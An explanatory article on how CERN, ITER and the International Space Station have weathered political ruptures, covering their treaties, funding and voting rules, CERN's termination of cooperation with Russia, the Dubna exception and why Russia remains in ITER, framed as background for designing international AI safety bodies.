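# How CERN, ITER and the International Space Station survived political ruptures, and what this suggests for international AI safety bodies

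## What are CERN, ITER and the International Space Station, and what would it mean for them to survive?

CERN, ITER and the International Space Station are scientific projects that groups of governments jointly run and fund under treaties. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory on the edge of Geneva. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France. The space station is a laboratory in low Earth orbit where crews from several countries live for months at a time. All three projects have continued through Russia's invasion of Ukraine, US and European sanctions on Russia, Britain's departure from the European Union, and cuts to funding that governments had promised.

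People who design international bodies for artificial intelligence study them for that reason, and some have borrowed CERN's name for their proposals. An AI body would probably need rival states as members, and China, Russia and the United States all sit on ITER's council. The parallel is loose, though, because many AI proposals call for something like checking whether members keep an arms-control promise, and none of the three projects does that.

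### What each project does, and who decides

CERN's best-known machine is the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring where physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012. The laboratory was founded because, after the Second World War, new accelerators cost more than any one western European country could comfortably pay. Lew Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* begins its history with a 1949 message from the French physicist Louis de Broglie to a cultural conference in Lausanne. A resolution by UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, followed in 1950, and a provisional council in 1952. Twelve states, including West Germany and communist Yugoslavia, then signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). The convention limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", rules out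 military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members, most recently Estonia (2024) and Slovenia (2025). Each sends two delegates to the Council, one representing its government and the other its scientists. Each country has one vote, although Germany pays about 20% of the members' contributions and Estonia less than 0.2%. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as possible, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. The budget needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and admitting a new member requires the consent of every existing one.

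ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. The ITER Organization's *FAQs* give the target as 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. The machine is meant to show that a fusion power plant could work, but will not generate electricity itself. The organisation says its members share the job because none has the money and skills to do it alone. The United States left the project in the late 1990s, while ITER was still being designed, and rejoined before the parties signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), or ITER Agreement.

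The European Union's countries belong to ITER only through its legal member, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), so France, where the reactor stands, has no seat of its own. ITER's council looks for consensus first. If that fails, it votes, with each member's vote weighted to reflect its contribution. The council must be unanimous on the biggest decisions, including the choice of director-general, the total budget, the division of costs and the admission of new members, so any one of the seven members can block those.

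The space station began as an American project in January 1984, when the US president told NASA, the American space agency, to build a permanently crewed station and invited allies to join. Canada, Japan and a group of European states signed a first agreement with the United States in 1988. In December 1993 the partners invited Russia because they wanted its experience with its own station, Mir. The treaty that covers all the partners dates from January 1998, and its text is in a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999).

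Fifteen governments signed the space station agreement. According to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, it entered into force for Russia and the United States in March 2001, when crews had already been living aboard for months. The database lists Britain as having signed but not ratified. The European states count as one partner, so there are five partners in total. The United States leads overall management, each partner keeps control of the modules it supplied, and the management bodies aim for consensus. Separate memoranda between NASA and the other agencies cover what happens when consensus fails.

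For the cost figures in the table, the sources are CERN's scale of contributions for 2026 and ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025).

| | CERN | ITER | International Space Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Convention of 1953, in force since 1954 | ITER Agreement of 2006, in force since 2007 | Intergovernmental agreement of 1998, in force since 2001 |
| Current members | 25 states | China, the EU (through Euratom), India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States | Canada, Japan, Russia, the United States, and a group of European states acting as one partner |
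| Yearly cost | 1,232 million Swiss francs from members (2026) | Contributions of €386 million in cash and €216 million in kind (2024); members' own agencies spend more | No common budget: each partner funds its own part and a share of joint running costs |
| Form of contribution | Cash | Parts, buildings and staff, plus cash | Modules, transport and services, with barter where possible |
| Voting rule | One vote per state; usually a simple majority, two-thirds for the budget | Consensus, then weighted votes; unanimity on the biggest decisions | Consensus as the goal; fallback rules in memoranda with NASA |

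### Three ways to pay

CERN gets most of its money from assessed contributions, which its members owe under a treaty according to an agreed formula. A government owes the money even if it dislikes a decision of the CERN Council. CERN's documents call these payments annual contributions, and in Britain they are often called subscriptions. The formula is based on each country's national income, and the Council resets the scale every three years. For 2026, Germany owes 251.9 million Swiss francs and Estonia owes 2.1 million.

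A voluntary contribution is one that a government may give or withhold each year without breaking a treaty. For example, CERN's convention allows gifts on top of the subscriptions, and a donor that gave extra one year could stop the next.

The station's funding falls between the two. Under Article 15 of the station agreement, every partner's financial obligations depend on appropriations, which are a legislature's decisions, usually made yearly, to release money. The partners promise only their "best efforts" to obtain it. If the US Congress refused to pay for the station, the United States would have to notify and consult the other partners, but it would not necessarily have broken the agreement.

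An in-kind contribution consists of parts, equipment or staff instead of cash. In October 2026, European companies finished the last of Europe's sections of ITER's reaction chamber, which counts towards what Europe owes, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). One practical reason for contributing in kind is that changes in exchange rates do not alter the value of a part, according to *What is the European contribution to ITER?*, a fact sheet from Fusion for Energy, the EU's ITER agency. Another is that the money goes to each member's own industry, which learns how to build fusion machines.

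In-kind payment also makes ITER's real cost hard to determine. ITER Organization's *ITER Members* puts the in-kind share at nine-tenths of all contributions, but cash is the larger item in the 2024 accounts. Part of the gap is probably due to bookkeeping, because the accounts credit parts at values the members agreed in advance rather than at what the factories charged. Fusion for Energy's *Budget 2026* (2026) comes to €1.02 billion, well above the total contributions the central organisation booked from all seven members in 2024. In-kind payment matters for durability mainly because a missing part is harder to replace than a missing payment. Other members can cover a cash shortfall within a budget round, but somebody has to design, order and manufacture a substitute magnet.

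### Four ways to part

Withdrawal is a member's own decision to leave. Spain joined CERN in 1961, left in 1969 and returned in 1983. Under CERN's convention, a country that gave notice at any point in 2027 would remain a member, and owe its subscription, until the end of 2028. The space station's partners can leave with one year's notice, while ITER's withdrawal terms are stricter.

Expulsion means that the other members remove one against its will, which they can do only where the treaty allows it. At CERN, two-thirds of all the members can end the membership of a state that "fails to fulfil its obligations under this Convention". Those obligations cover matters such as paying contributions and not putting national pressure on the staff. On the face of the text, invading a neighbour does not breach any of them. The ITER and station agreements have no expulsion clause.

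A suspended member stays in the organisation but loses some of its rights. CERN suspends a state's vote once its unpaid contributions exceed the total due for the current year and the year before, unless two-thirds of the members accept that the cause was beyond its control. Bulgaria, whose contribution for 2026 is 5.2 million francs, would reach that limit with roughly 10 million unpaid.

Non-renewal applies to countries that take part through a cooperation agreement, a time-limited contract between an organisation and a non-member. ITER has had one with Kazakhstan since 2017, and it would have lapsed if the two sides had not extended it for five years in 2025. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 by not renewing their agreement. Because Russia had never been a member, CERN did not have to expel it or prove that it had broken any rule.

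### Four tests of survival

Whether a project has "survived" depends on which of these questions one asks:

1. Does the organisation still exist in law?
2. Are its members still in?
3. Does it still produce what its founders set it up to produce?
4. Is its purpose as broad as it was?

The legal test is the easiest to pass. CERN dissolves automatically only if it has fewer than five members, so twenty of its present 25 could leave without triggering dissolution. But Germany, Britain and France together pay 48% of the subscriptions, and without them the laboratory probably could not run anything like its present programme.

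The ITER Agreement lasts 35 years from October 2007 and reserves the final five for shutting the machine down, which would end experiments in about 2037. But *Nuclear fusion*, Evroux's 2026 briefing for the European Parliament, gives 2039 as the expected date for operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel mixture that ITER needs to reach its target. On that schedule, the time allowed for experiments would end before the main ones began. The ITER council can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but all seven members, including Russia and the United States, would have to agree to this by October 2036, whatever their relations are by then.

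Membership lists can also mislead. CERN's does not show that Russia left, and ITER's still has seven members, although Britain, which took part through Euratom, dropped out after Brexit. The second test therefore has to cover countries that took part without being members in their own right.

Output is harder to judge because big machines run late even without political trouble. Nuclear Engineering International gives 2018 as ITER's original date for first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place. The council moved that to 2025, and in June 2024 the project announced another plan. Assembly has since gone better. In July 2026 World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that the sixth of the reactor's nine main modules was in place almost six months early, and according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), the seventh followed in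 late November. A delay counts as political damage only if a quarrel or a withheld payment caused it, and with ITER the causes are hard to separate.

Retiring an old station on a date that all the partners have accepted is not a failure of cooperation, though ending it early because one partner had walked out would be. In July 2026 a Russian Soyuz spacecraft took two Russians and an American to the station, and the two countries agreed to keep it running through 2030 and then wind it down, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). That date may change. In October Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said that the partners were discussing an extension to 2032, according to *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

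The result is mixed for each project. CERN is legally secure, has more members than ever and still does particle physics, but without its agreement with Russia it does less of what its website calls bringing nations together. ITER still has the seven members that signed in 2006 and its original goal, but it has not yet made any plasma. The space station is the only one of the three whose hardware has a retirement date, but its treaty has no expiry date and could remain in force after the station is gone.

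## Why did CERN end its cooperation with Russia, and what did that cost?

CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes because most of its member governments no longer wanted to work with a country that had invaded Ukraine. Russia was only an observer, so it could attend CERN Council meetings but not vote, and its scientists took part under a cooperation agreement that either side could end. The break did CERN fairly little harm, partly because the Council took almost three years to complete it. It harmed physicists at Russian institutes much more, especially the younger ones.

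### From suspension to termination

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, sending some of its troops through Belarus. On 8 March the CERN Council held an extraordinary meeting, suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutes. The loss of observer status mattered little in itself, because Russia held it only for matters concerning the construction and operation of the Large Hadron Collider (CERN Council, 2022).

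A second round of measures, on 25 March, changed daily work more. CERN stopped exchanging money, equipment and staff with Russian and Belarusian institutes and called off joint events. It also stopped offering people from those institutes new contracts of association, which visiting researchers need to work at the laboratory, though those who already had contracts could stay. In June 2022 the Council declared, in *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), that it intended to end the agreement with Russia when it expired in late 2024, but that it would follow the war and might decide otherwise. Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, called this "leaving the door ajar", according to the news report *Atom-smashing CERN to 'terminate' work with Russia, Belarus* (2022).

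The fullest account of what happened next is The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024), which draws on conversations with more than a dozen people who knew about the talks, most of them anonymous. In August 2023 CERN's managers gave the member governments a confidential fact sheet. About 850 Russian and Belarusian scientists were still working with the laboratory, and the managers considered 55 of them "mission critical" for operating the collider. They also flagged about 100 cases as potential "security problems", a phrase the newspaper's sources would not explain. In October the Council put off its decision until December, mainly to consider what would happen to these people.

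The CERN Council voted by secret ballot on 15 December 2023. Seventeen countries voted against continuing the agreements, and Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. France, which hosts CERN with Switzerland, voted with the majority. The discussion that morning was short because governments had already made their decisions. One ambassador in Geneva told The Geneva Observer that the real discussions took place in ministries, and the physicist John Ellis, who worked at CERN for 38 years, thought Britain's science minister had simply followed a position set at the top of the government.

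CERN's cooperation with Belarus was to end on 27 June 2024 and its cooperation with Russia on 30 November 2024, according to the official record, CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023). The Council also ended the separate memoranda under which Russian and Belarusian institutes took part in individual experiments. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024).

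### Notice instead of expulsion

CERN's cooperation agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically for another five unless one side gives written notice at least six months before the end (CERN, 2023). If the Council had done nothing, Belarus's agreement would have renewed in June 2024 and Russia's in November. The deadline for giving Belarus notice was 27 December 2023, twelve days after the vote.

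CERN could give notice without finding that Russia had broken its obligations. Expelling a member would have required such a finding, so the CERN case is a poor guide to ITER, where Russia is a full member. Even European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026), a Ukrainian article against Russia's role in ITER, concedes that CERN is not a legal analogue.

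The voting rule made giving notice harder than it sounds. The Council's June 2022 resolution needed the support of two-thirds of all member states, not just of those voting. CERN had 23 members at the December ballot, so under the same rule ending the agreement took 16 votes, and an abstention had the same effect as a vote to continue. Seventeen countries voted to end it, one more than necessary. If two of them had also abstained, Russia's agreement would have run until late 2029.

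### What CERN lost, and what Russian physicists lost

About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). The Geneva Observer reported that there were about 500 Russian and Belarusian scientists by the December 2023 vote, a third of whom lived permanently around Geneva. The final break affected about 350 people, according to Glavnoe's *CERN stops co-operation with Russian scientists* (2024), a Ukrainian news item based on Swiss reporting. These counts do not all cover the same group. The 1,000, for example, includes several hundred people from the international institute in Dubna, near Moscow, which kept its own agreement.

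Whether scientists could stay depended on their employer, not their nationality. A Russian physicist employed by a German or American university could continue working at CERN, so colleagues spent more than two years helping people find new employers. About 90 found posts in Europe or the United States and stayed at CERN, a press officer told Physics Today. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's director for research and computing, said that a few dozen scientists could not or did not want to return to Russia. Some had signed statements against their government. CERN also gave priority to people essential to running the accelerator or the experiments, and many of the 55 "mission critical" scientists were probably among the 90. Most of the remaining fall in numbers may have been ordinary turnover, since CERN was signing no new contracts to replace people who left.

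The financial loss was small. Mnich said CERN and its partners had to find 2.3 million Swiss francs a year to replace Russia's payments towards maintaining and operating the experiments. That is slightly more than Estonia's subscription. They also had to replace 50 million francs of in-kind contributions to the accelerator and detector upgrades. This is about 4% of what CERN's members pay in a year, and they could spread the cost over several years.

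The loss of know-how is harder to measure. Scientists from Russian institutes had helped to design, build and run ATLAS, one of the four large experiments at the collider, and ATLAS spent the notice period passing their tasks to other members. The Institute of Nuclear Physics in Siberia was also handing over its work and expected to finish by November 2024, according to World Nuclear News. Mnich thought the handover had worked in most cases, but told Physics Today, "There may be exceptions where science will suffer."

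The collider itself shows no obvious damage. In July 2024, five months before the Russian departure, Mnich (2024) described in *Report from CERN* a very good start to the year's run and a higher data target. In 2026 the Council congratulated the staff on the "excellent performance" of that year's run (CERN Council, *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council*, 2026). The detector upgrades were running late in 2024, but Mnich attributed the delays to technical problems, such as trouble with sensors and chips. Replacing Russian parts may have added to the work, though he did not give it as an example.

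CERN could absorb the break because it did not depend on Russia the way some partners in big projects depend on each other. It owned the accelerator, and Russian institutes supplied perhaps one in twelve of its roughly 12,000 collaborating scientists. Other institutes had almost three years, from the first sanctions to the last day of cooperation, to learn the Russian institutes' jobs. A sudden break in March 2022, with none of the 55 critical people replaced, might have gone much worse.

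For Russian institutes there was no comparable substitute, because no other accelerator reaches such high energies. About 100 PhD students had to leave. CERN let them keep access to its data for a year to finish their theses, and it allowed departing scientists to go on signing papers for a year, as it does for anyone who leaves an experiment. One Russian physicist, quoted in Meduza's *Concerning CERN*, said that the roughly 100 people with long experience at CERN would find jobs in Europe, but that young people in Russia had no prospects in cutting-edge experimental physics. (Meduza, an independent Russian news site, was republishing an article by the science outlet T-invariant.)

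### The quarrel over author lists

While the Council was still deciding what to do, scientists in the four large collaborations at the collider, ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb, were disputing who could sign their papers. Each collaboration has up to 4,000 scientists, and by custom its papers name every member, followed by the institutes that employ them.

From March 2022 this custom conflicted with national sanctions. *Science4Peace in difficult times* (Van Mechelen, 2023) recounts that DESY, Germany's main particle physics laboratory, banned publications with co-authors from Russian institutes. DESY physicists belonged to the same collaborations as the Russians, so no single author list could satisfy everybody. The collaborations kept collecting and analysing data, but they held back papers from journals while their members argued for about a year.

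A solution came in February 2023, when members of the four collaboration boards voted together on three options for listing scientists from Russian and Belarusian institutes and from Dubna. Option C got the most support, according to a slide by Mnich in *Author list in publications* (Parsamyan and Tessarotto, 2023). Under this option, the scientists would still sign with their names and an ORCID, a number that identifies an individual researcher, but "Affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN" would replace the institute's name. Dubna staff got a variant with "international laboratory".

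The rest of the compromise dealt with credit. Journals would receive the complete list of institutes, but the list would not be public. The papers would not thank Russian or Belarusian funding agencies, although experiments would issue certificates of the agencies' contributions on request. COMPASS, a smaller CERN experiment, prepared to apply the same wording to the Lebedev Physical Institute in Moscow and Tomsk Polytechnic University, among others.

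Individuals therefore kept their credit, but their employers lost theirs, at least in public. Critics of sanctions still disliked this arrangement because it marked out authors by the country of their institute. *A Science4Peace initiative* (Ellis, Ali, Barone and 23 others, 2024) called it discriminatory and preferred the solution of Belle II, an experiment in Japan. Belle II removed everybody's affiliation and added a note that its acknowledgements did not endorse the statements of any institute or government. That treats all authors alike, but it also takes public credit away from institutes nobody objects to.

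Option C also depended on the cooperation agreements. Ten months after the collaborations adopted Option C, the Council voted to end the agreements with Russia and Belarus.

### Why the Dubna agreement survived

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) is the major exception to CERN's break with Russia. Soviet-bloc governments founded it in Dubna in 1956 in response to CERN. It is an intergovernmental organisation whose members include Armenia, Kazakhstan, Vietnam and two EU countries, Bulgaria and Romania. CERN's present agreement with JINR dates from January 2010 and renews every five years. In June 2024 the CERN Council decided not to terminate the agreement at its expiry date of 27 January 2025, according to the Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024).

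According to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*, CERN's spokesman, Arnaud Marsollier, said CERN treated the Dubna institute differently because it is international. That reason is rather weak. *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) found that the Russian government pays over 80% of the institute's budget of nearly $200 million and that 93% of its staff are Russian citizens. The Council had already noted in a companion resolution of June 2022, also titled *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement*, that the institute had close ties to the Russian government, which provided most of its money.

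The voting rule explains more about why Dubna kept its agreement. T-invariant's sources said that 13 of the 23 member states voted to end it, a majority but three short of the two-thirds needed. According to Swissinfo, only Hungary clearly opposed ending it, which would mean that nine abstained. Hungary's delegate, László Lengyel, said that his vote was not political and that he wanted to continue a research collaboration that worked well. An earlier attempt in March 2024 had also failed, and T-invariant's sources thought Germany's abstention had decided it. The Council does not publish its votes, so all these numbers depend on journalists' sources. If they are right, the agreement survived because it renewed by default. It would have ended if each extension had needed approval from two-thirds of the members.

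What survived is limited. Dubna and its staff can remain in the experiments they already belong to, as Mnich told fellow physicists two weeks after the vote, but the restrictions of 2022 still apply:

- no contracts of association for newcomers from Russian or Belarusian institutes, so in practice only people who were already involved with CERN can take part;
- no new joint projects and no jointly organised events;
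- no observer status for either organisation at the other, and no seats on each other's scientific committees.

Moscow further restricted the route through Dubna. Some physicists had hoped that scientists from other Russian institutes could keep working at CERN by taking a second affiliation there. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre, and influences President Putin on science, forbade his staff to try it. According to Meduza, he also called the break with CERN a "gift" to Russia because it would bring trained specialists home.

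CERN's agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna is still in force in 2026 and runs until January 2030. It allows 321 Dubna scientists to be associated with CERN, according to Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research 'deeply embedded' in Russia's military efforts* (2026). Dubna's director gives a lower figure of 180 employees working with CERN, and the difference may come from who counts as active. Either figure makes this exception large compared with the roughly 350 people whom the final break affected.

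Ukraine put the Dubna institute under sanctions in August 2025, and Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian-born physicist who works on ATLAS for France's national research centre, wants other governments to follow. Hryn'ova documented the institute's ties to its neighbours in the town, including Raduga, which designed cruise missiles that Russia has fired at Ukrainian cities. The institute's research plan for 2016 listed Raduga as a participant in its computing project. In 2014 institute staff tested electronics both in a particle beam at CERN and at Raduga's premises, where a military representative supervised the work. At least 80 of the institute's 212 Russian partners are under sanctions, but that total depends heavily on Ukraine's own list, which covers 71 of them, while the European Union's covers 20.

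Most of this evidence comes from Dubna's own plans and reports, which makes the ties hard to dispute. Hryn'ova claims that the openness of the collaboration makes it possible for knowledge gained at CERN to be used in missiles, but the evidence does not prove that this has happened. When Physics World asked for a response, the institute's spokesman said nobody in its administration could comment.

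Dubna is rebuilding its international ties outside CERN. KEK, Japan's high-energy physics laboratory, signed a new cooperation agreement with Dubna in February 2026, according to JINR (2026). In July, Dubna also sponsored a major particle physics conference in Brazil over the objections of Ukraine's representative at CERN, Borys Grynyov, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Missile-Tied Institute Faces Scrutiny After Sponsoring Physics Conference in Brazil* (2026). The published record of the CERN Council's June 2026 session has no item on either Russia or Dubna.

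### What CERN did in earlier wars

CERN had imposed sanctions on a country only once before. In 1992, during the war in Bosnia, it suspended cooperation with Yugoslavia, which had helped to found the laboratory but was no longer a member. CERN was then carrying out a measure that the UN Security Council had already agreed on. In 2022 Russia could veto any such resolution, so the CERN Council could cite only a UN General Assembly vote and had to make the political judgement itself.

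The Yugoslav case also suggests that a break need not be permanent. Serbia, the largest part of the country under sanctions in 1992, is now a full member of CERN and was one of the six states that abstained in the vote on Russia.

CERN treated the Soviet Union differently. Senior scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and CERN met in Geneva in 1959 to discuss cooperation on accelerators, according to CERN (2010). CERN and Dubna exchanged staff and equipment throughout the Cold War, and CERN's first formal agreement with the Soviet Union dates from 1967. CERN imposed no sanctions when Soviet tanks entered Prague in 1968 or Afghanistan in 1979, and it did not react strongly to the annexation of Crimea in 2014. Dubna became an observer at the CERN Council that December, according to CERN Courier's *CERN-JINR reciprocal observers* (2015), and CERN signed a new cooperation agreement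 with Russia in 2019.

Critics of the 2023 decision see a double standard in this history, and they have a point, but CERN's membership had changed. During most of the Cold War, nearly all its members were western European states. The Council that voted in 2023 included Poland, the Czech Republic and Romania. Russia, which did not belong to CERN, had attacked Ukraine, which had been an associate member, a status with fewer rights than full membership, since October 2016.

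### The argument over "science for peace"

CERN's unofficial motto was "science for peace", and both supporters and opponents of the break appealed to it. Supporters argued that the laboratory could not bring nations together by working with institutions that backed an invasion. Heads of Russian institutes had publicly supported the war, and the Council condemned their statements in March 2022. CERN's convention rules out military work, but in Hryn'ova's view the Russian institutes were doing military research and research with both civilian and military uses. A Ukrainian scientist who worked with CERN said that continuing would make every crime by Russia's forces look legitimate. Since Russian physicists could stay if they found another employer, the sanction affected institutions more than individuals.

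Gerson Sher, a retired American official who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successor states, also supports cutting ties. He thinks CERN should boycott Dubna if Dubna's scientists are helping the war effort. He rejected the comparison with the Cold War, telling Physics Today that Ukraine is "a hot war," but he expects scientific relations to resume when the fighting ends. In The Geneva Observer, one Council member disputed the idea that physics stands apart from politics and cited Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb.

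The opposing case comes mainly from the Science4Peace Forum, which physicists set up in March 2022. Its members condemn the invasion but argue that scientific sanctions put no pressure on the Kremlin and isolate the Russians most likely to oppose it. Hundreds of Russian physicists working with CERN had signed an open letter against the war. Sasha Glazov, a physicist from Dubna who works at DESY, warned that young Russians who cannot get to CERN may turn to China, or to research that serves the military. Isolationists in Moscow such as Kovalchuk welcomed the break, which gives the forum's argument some support.

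Nobody has shown that the decision affected the war, and most of its supporters did not promise that it would. They wanted CERN to stop lending its name and technology to institutions on the side of the aggressor, and arguments about whether sanctions work do not really address that aim.

Ali and colleagues raised a more practical worry when they asked why other countries would put money and people into a project whose members might later exclude them. Russian institutes had supplied parts of the detectors, including a piece of CMS made from more than a million brass shell casings from the Soviet navy. Once the agreements ended, the scientists who had contributed these parts lost access to them and to the data they had helped collect. Ellis put the risk more bluntly: "Peaceful scientific collaboration can now be terminated for political reasons."

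So far, other countries have continued to seek closer ties with CERN. Brazil became an associate member in March 2024, three months after the vote, and Chile and Ireland had applied for the same status by that summer, according to Mnich. The Council has since approved a cooperation agreement with Indonesia. Diena.lt's *Premjeras prašys CERN priimti Lietuvą visateise nare* (2026) reported that Lithuania's prime minister was preparing in August 2026 to ask for full membership. But none of these countries has much reason to fear that European governments will one day want to exclude it.

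China is a better test. According to the Chinese-language report *欧洲核子研究中心与中国机构签约，机制性对话重启* (孙, 2026), CERN renewed a memorandum of cooperation with a consortium of 25 Chinese universities and research institutes in November 2026, and a CERN director praised the consortium's critical contributions to detectors, accelerator parts and computing. The report presents the signing as a restart of regular dialogue. The renewal is evidence that Chinese physicists still want to work at CERN after watching what happened to the Russians, but a memorandum between research institutes commits a government to very little. In June 2026 the Council approved the next design phase of the Future Circular Collider, the much larger machine that CERN hopes to build. If CERN asks China or other non-members to supply expensive parts for it, those countries will have to decide whether a five-year agreement that the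 Council can end on six months' notice protects them enough.

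## Why is Russia still a member of ITER?

Russia is still a member of ITER because the other members have no practical legal way to remove it and Russia has little reason to leave. Russia also makes parts that the reactor needs. When the European Union imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, it exempted ITER from a ban that could have stopped much of the project's work. The war has made deliveries from Russia slower and more expensive, but there is little evidence that it has delayed the reactor much. In 2026 ITER's managers signed a new research agreement with one of Russia's main nuclear institutes, which the treaty did not require them to do.

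### What the treaty allows

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* gives the council 26 powers, 12 of which require unanimity among the members. These 12 cover the budget, cost shares, admissions, the management structure, cooperation with non-members, loans and the policy on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, among other matters. Russia can block any of them, so Britain, for example, would need its approval for any new formal tie to the project, as Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023) pointed out.

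The council can decide other matters, such as the annual budget and senior appointments, by weighted vote. Europe pays almost half of the construction cost and the other six members pay about 9.1% each, so Russia has little weight in these votes.

None of the 26 powers allows the council to expel a member. The agreement also has no equivalent of CERN's rule that suspends the vote of a country in arrears. The other six members could try to get round this, but the obvious routes are closed:

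- They could amend the agreement to allow expulsion, but the council would have to recommend this unanimously and every party would have to ratify it, including Russia.
- They could terminate the agreement and start again without Russia, but termination also needs the consent of all the parties.
- They could give Russia's share of the work to someone else, but the council can reassign parts only with the consent of the members concerned.
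- They could all withdraw and leave Russia behind, except that Euratom, as the host, has no right to withdraw, and the reactor is on its territory.

General treaty law offers one way to remove Russia without its consent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), if one party commits a material breach, the others can agree unanimously to end the treaty between themselves and that party. But invading Ukraine did not breach the ITER Agreement, and Russia has kept delivering the parts it agreed to supply. China and India, which have not imposed sanctions on Russia, would also have to agree.

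In May 2025, three members of the European Parliament from the centre-right European People's Party asked the European Commission how it planned to end Russia's participation, according to *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* (2025), a page by KSE Institute, a research institute in Kyiv. They noted that the EU's plan to give up Russian energy was "silent on fusion energy". Teodorescu Måwe (2025), in *Russia’s involvement in ITER*, called Russia's full membership "deeply problematic", but conceded that in practice one party could not be excluded without endangering the whole project.

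Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, said in July 2025 that only Russia could decide to leave. He added that its influence was "minimised", according to Ground News's summary of Euractiv's reporting (2025). That is true of the weighted votes, but Russia has the same veto as the United States or the EU on the twelve matters that require unanimity.

### What leaving would cost Russia

Any member except the host has been able to give notice of withdrawal since October 2017, when the ITER agreement had been in force for ten years. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction costs. If it leaves after the reactor has started operating, it must also pay its share of the dismantling costs.

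If Russia gave notice in 2027, it would leave by the end of 2028, years before the first experiments. It would still owe everything it had promised towards construction. It would mainly save its share of the later running costs, but it would give up its vote and its claim to the results.

These terms are strict but hard to enforce. The agreement sends disputes to consultation and then mediation, and arbitration requires both sides' consent. A government that left and refused to pay might never have to face a court. The terms are therefore most likely to restrain a country that still wants something from the other members, as Russia does. Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026) reports that ITER's greatest benefit to Russia has been a superconductor industry of its own.

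### What Russia makes

Russia is responsible for 25 of the reactor's systems, and more than 50 Russian institutes and companies have worked on them, Sputnik reports. An account of a Russian visit by ITER (2026) and a Turkish news report, Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, between them mention these parts:

- Poloidal field magnet 1, one of six ring-shaped magnets that help to shape the plasma and hold it in place. It is nine metres wide and weighs 200 tonnes.
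- Superconductor for the magnets. A new plant in Glazov, on a site belonging to the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, can make 30 tonnes a year.
- Gyrotrons, which are tubes that produce powerful microwaves to heat the plasma.
- Electrical equipment, including switches, the heavy conductors known as busbars, and resistors that absorb energy from the magnets' power supply.
- Panels for the first wall, which faces the plasma, and the dome of the divertor, the exhaust system at the bottom of the chamber.

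Other members could make many of these parts. Japan, Europe and India also supply gyrotrons, and Europe built four of the six ring magnets in a workshop at the site. But a new supplier would have to set up production, pass ITER's tests and make a part that fits exactly between those from other countries. Someone would also have to pay for it, and changing the members' shares of the cost requires a unanimous vote. For a magnet, all this would probably take years.

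ITER is therefore a case of mutual dependence, in which no partner can run the project without the others' parts or skills. This dependence shrinks as the parts arrive. Once the magnet was in France, Russia could no longer withhold it. By July 2026, the site also had Russian gyrotrons and a Russian facility for testing port plugs, the large assemblies that fill the openings in the reactor chamber.

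### How the sanctions exemption works

*Council Regulation (EU) 2022/576* (Council of the EU, 2022), adopted six weeks after the invasion, bans support from any EU, Euratom or national programme to Russian bodies that the state owns or controls. Rosatom is one of these bodies, and European money reaches ITER through Euratom, so the ban could have made much of the joint work illegal. The EU therefore included a sanctions exemption for cooperation under the ITER Agreement, and another for cooperation between governments in space.

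The ITER exception is narrow. The same round of sanctions closed EU ports to Russian-flagged ships and EU roads to Russian hauliers, and the exception does not reopen either. It also does not reconnect the Russian banks that the EU had cut off from the SWIFT payment network.

The ITER Agreement also leaves some room for sanctions, because it does not require members to transfer equipment or technology when their export-control laws forbid it. A European government can refuse to send a sensitive item to Russia without breaching the treaty, while Russian parts continue to arrive in France.

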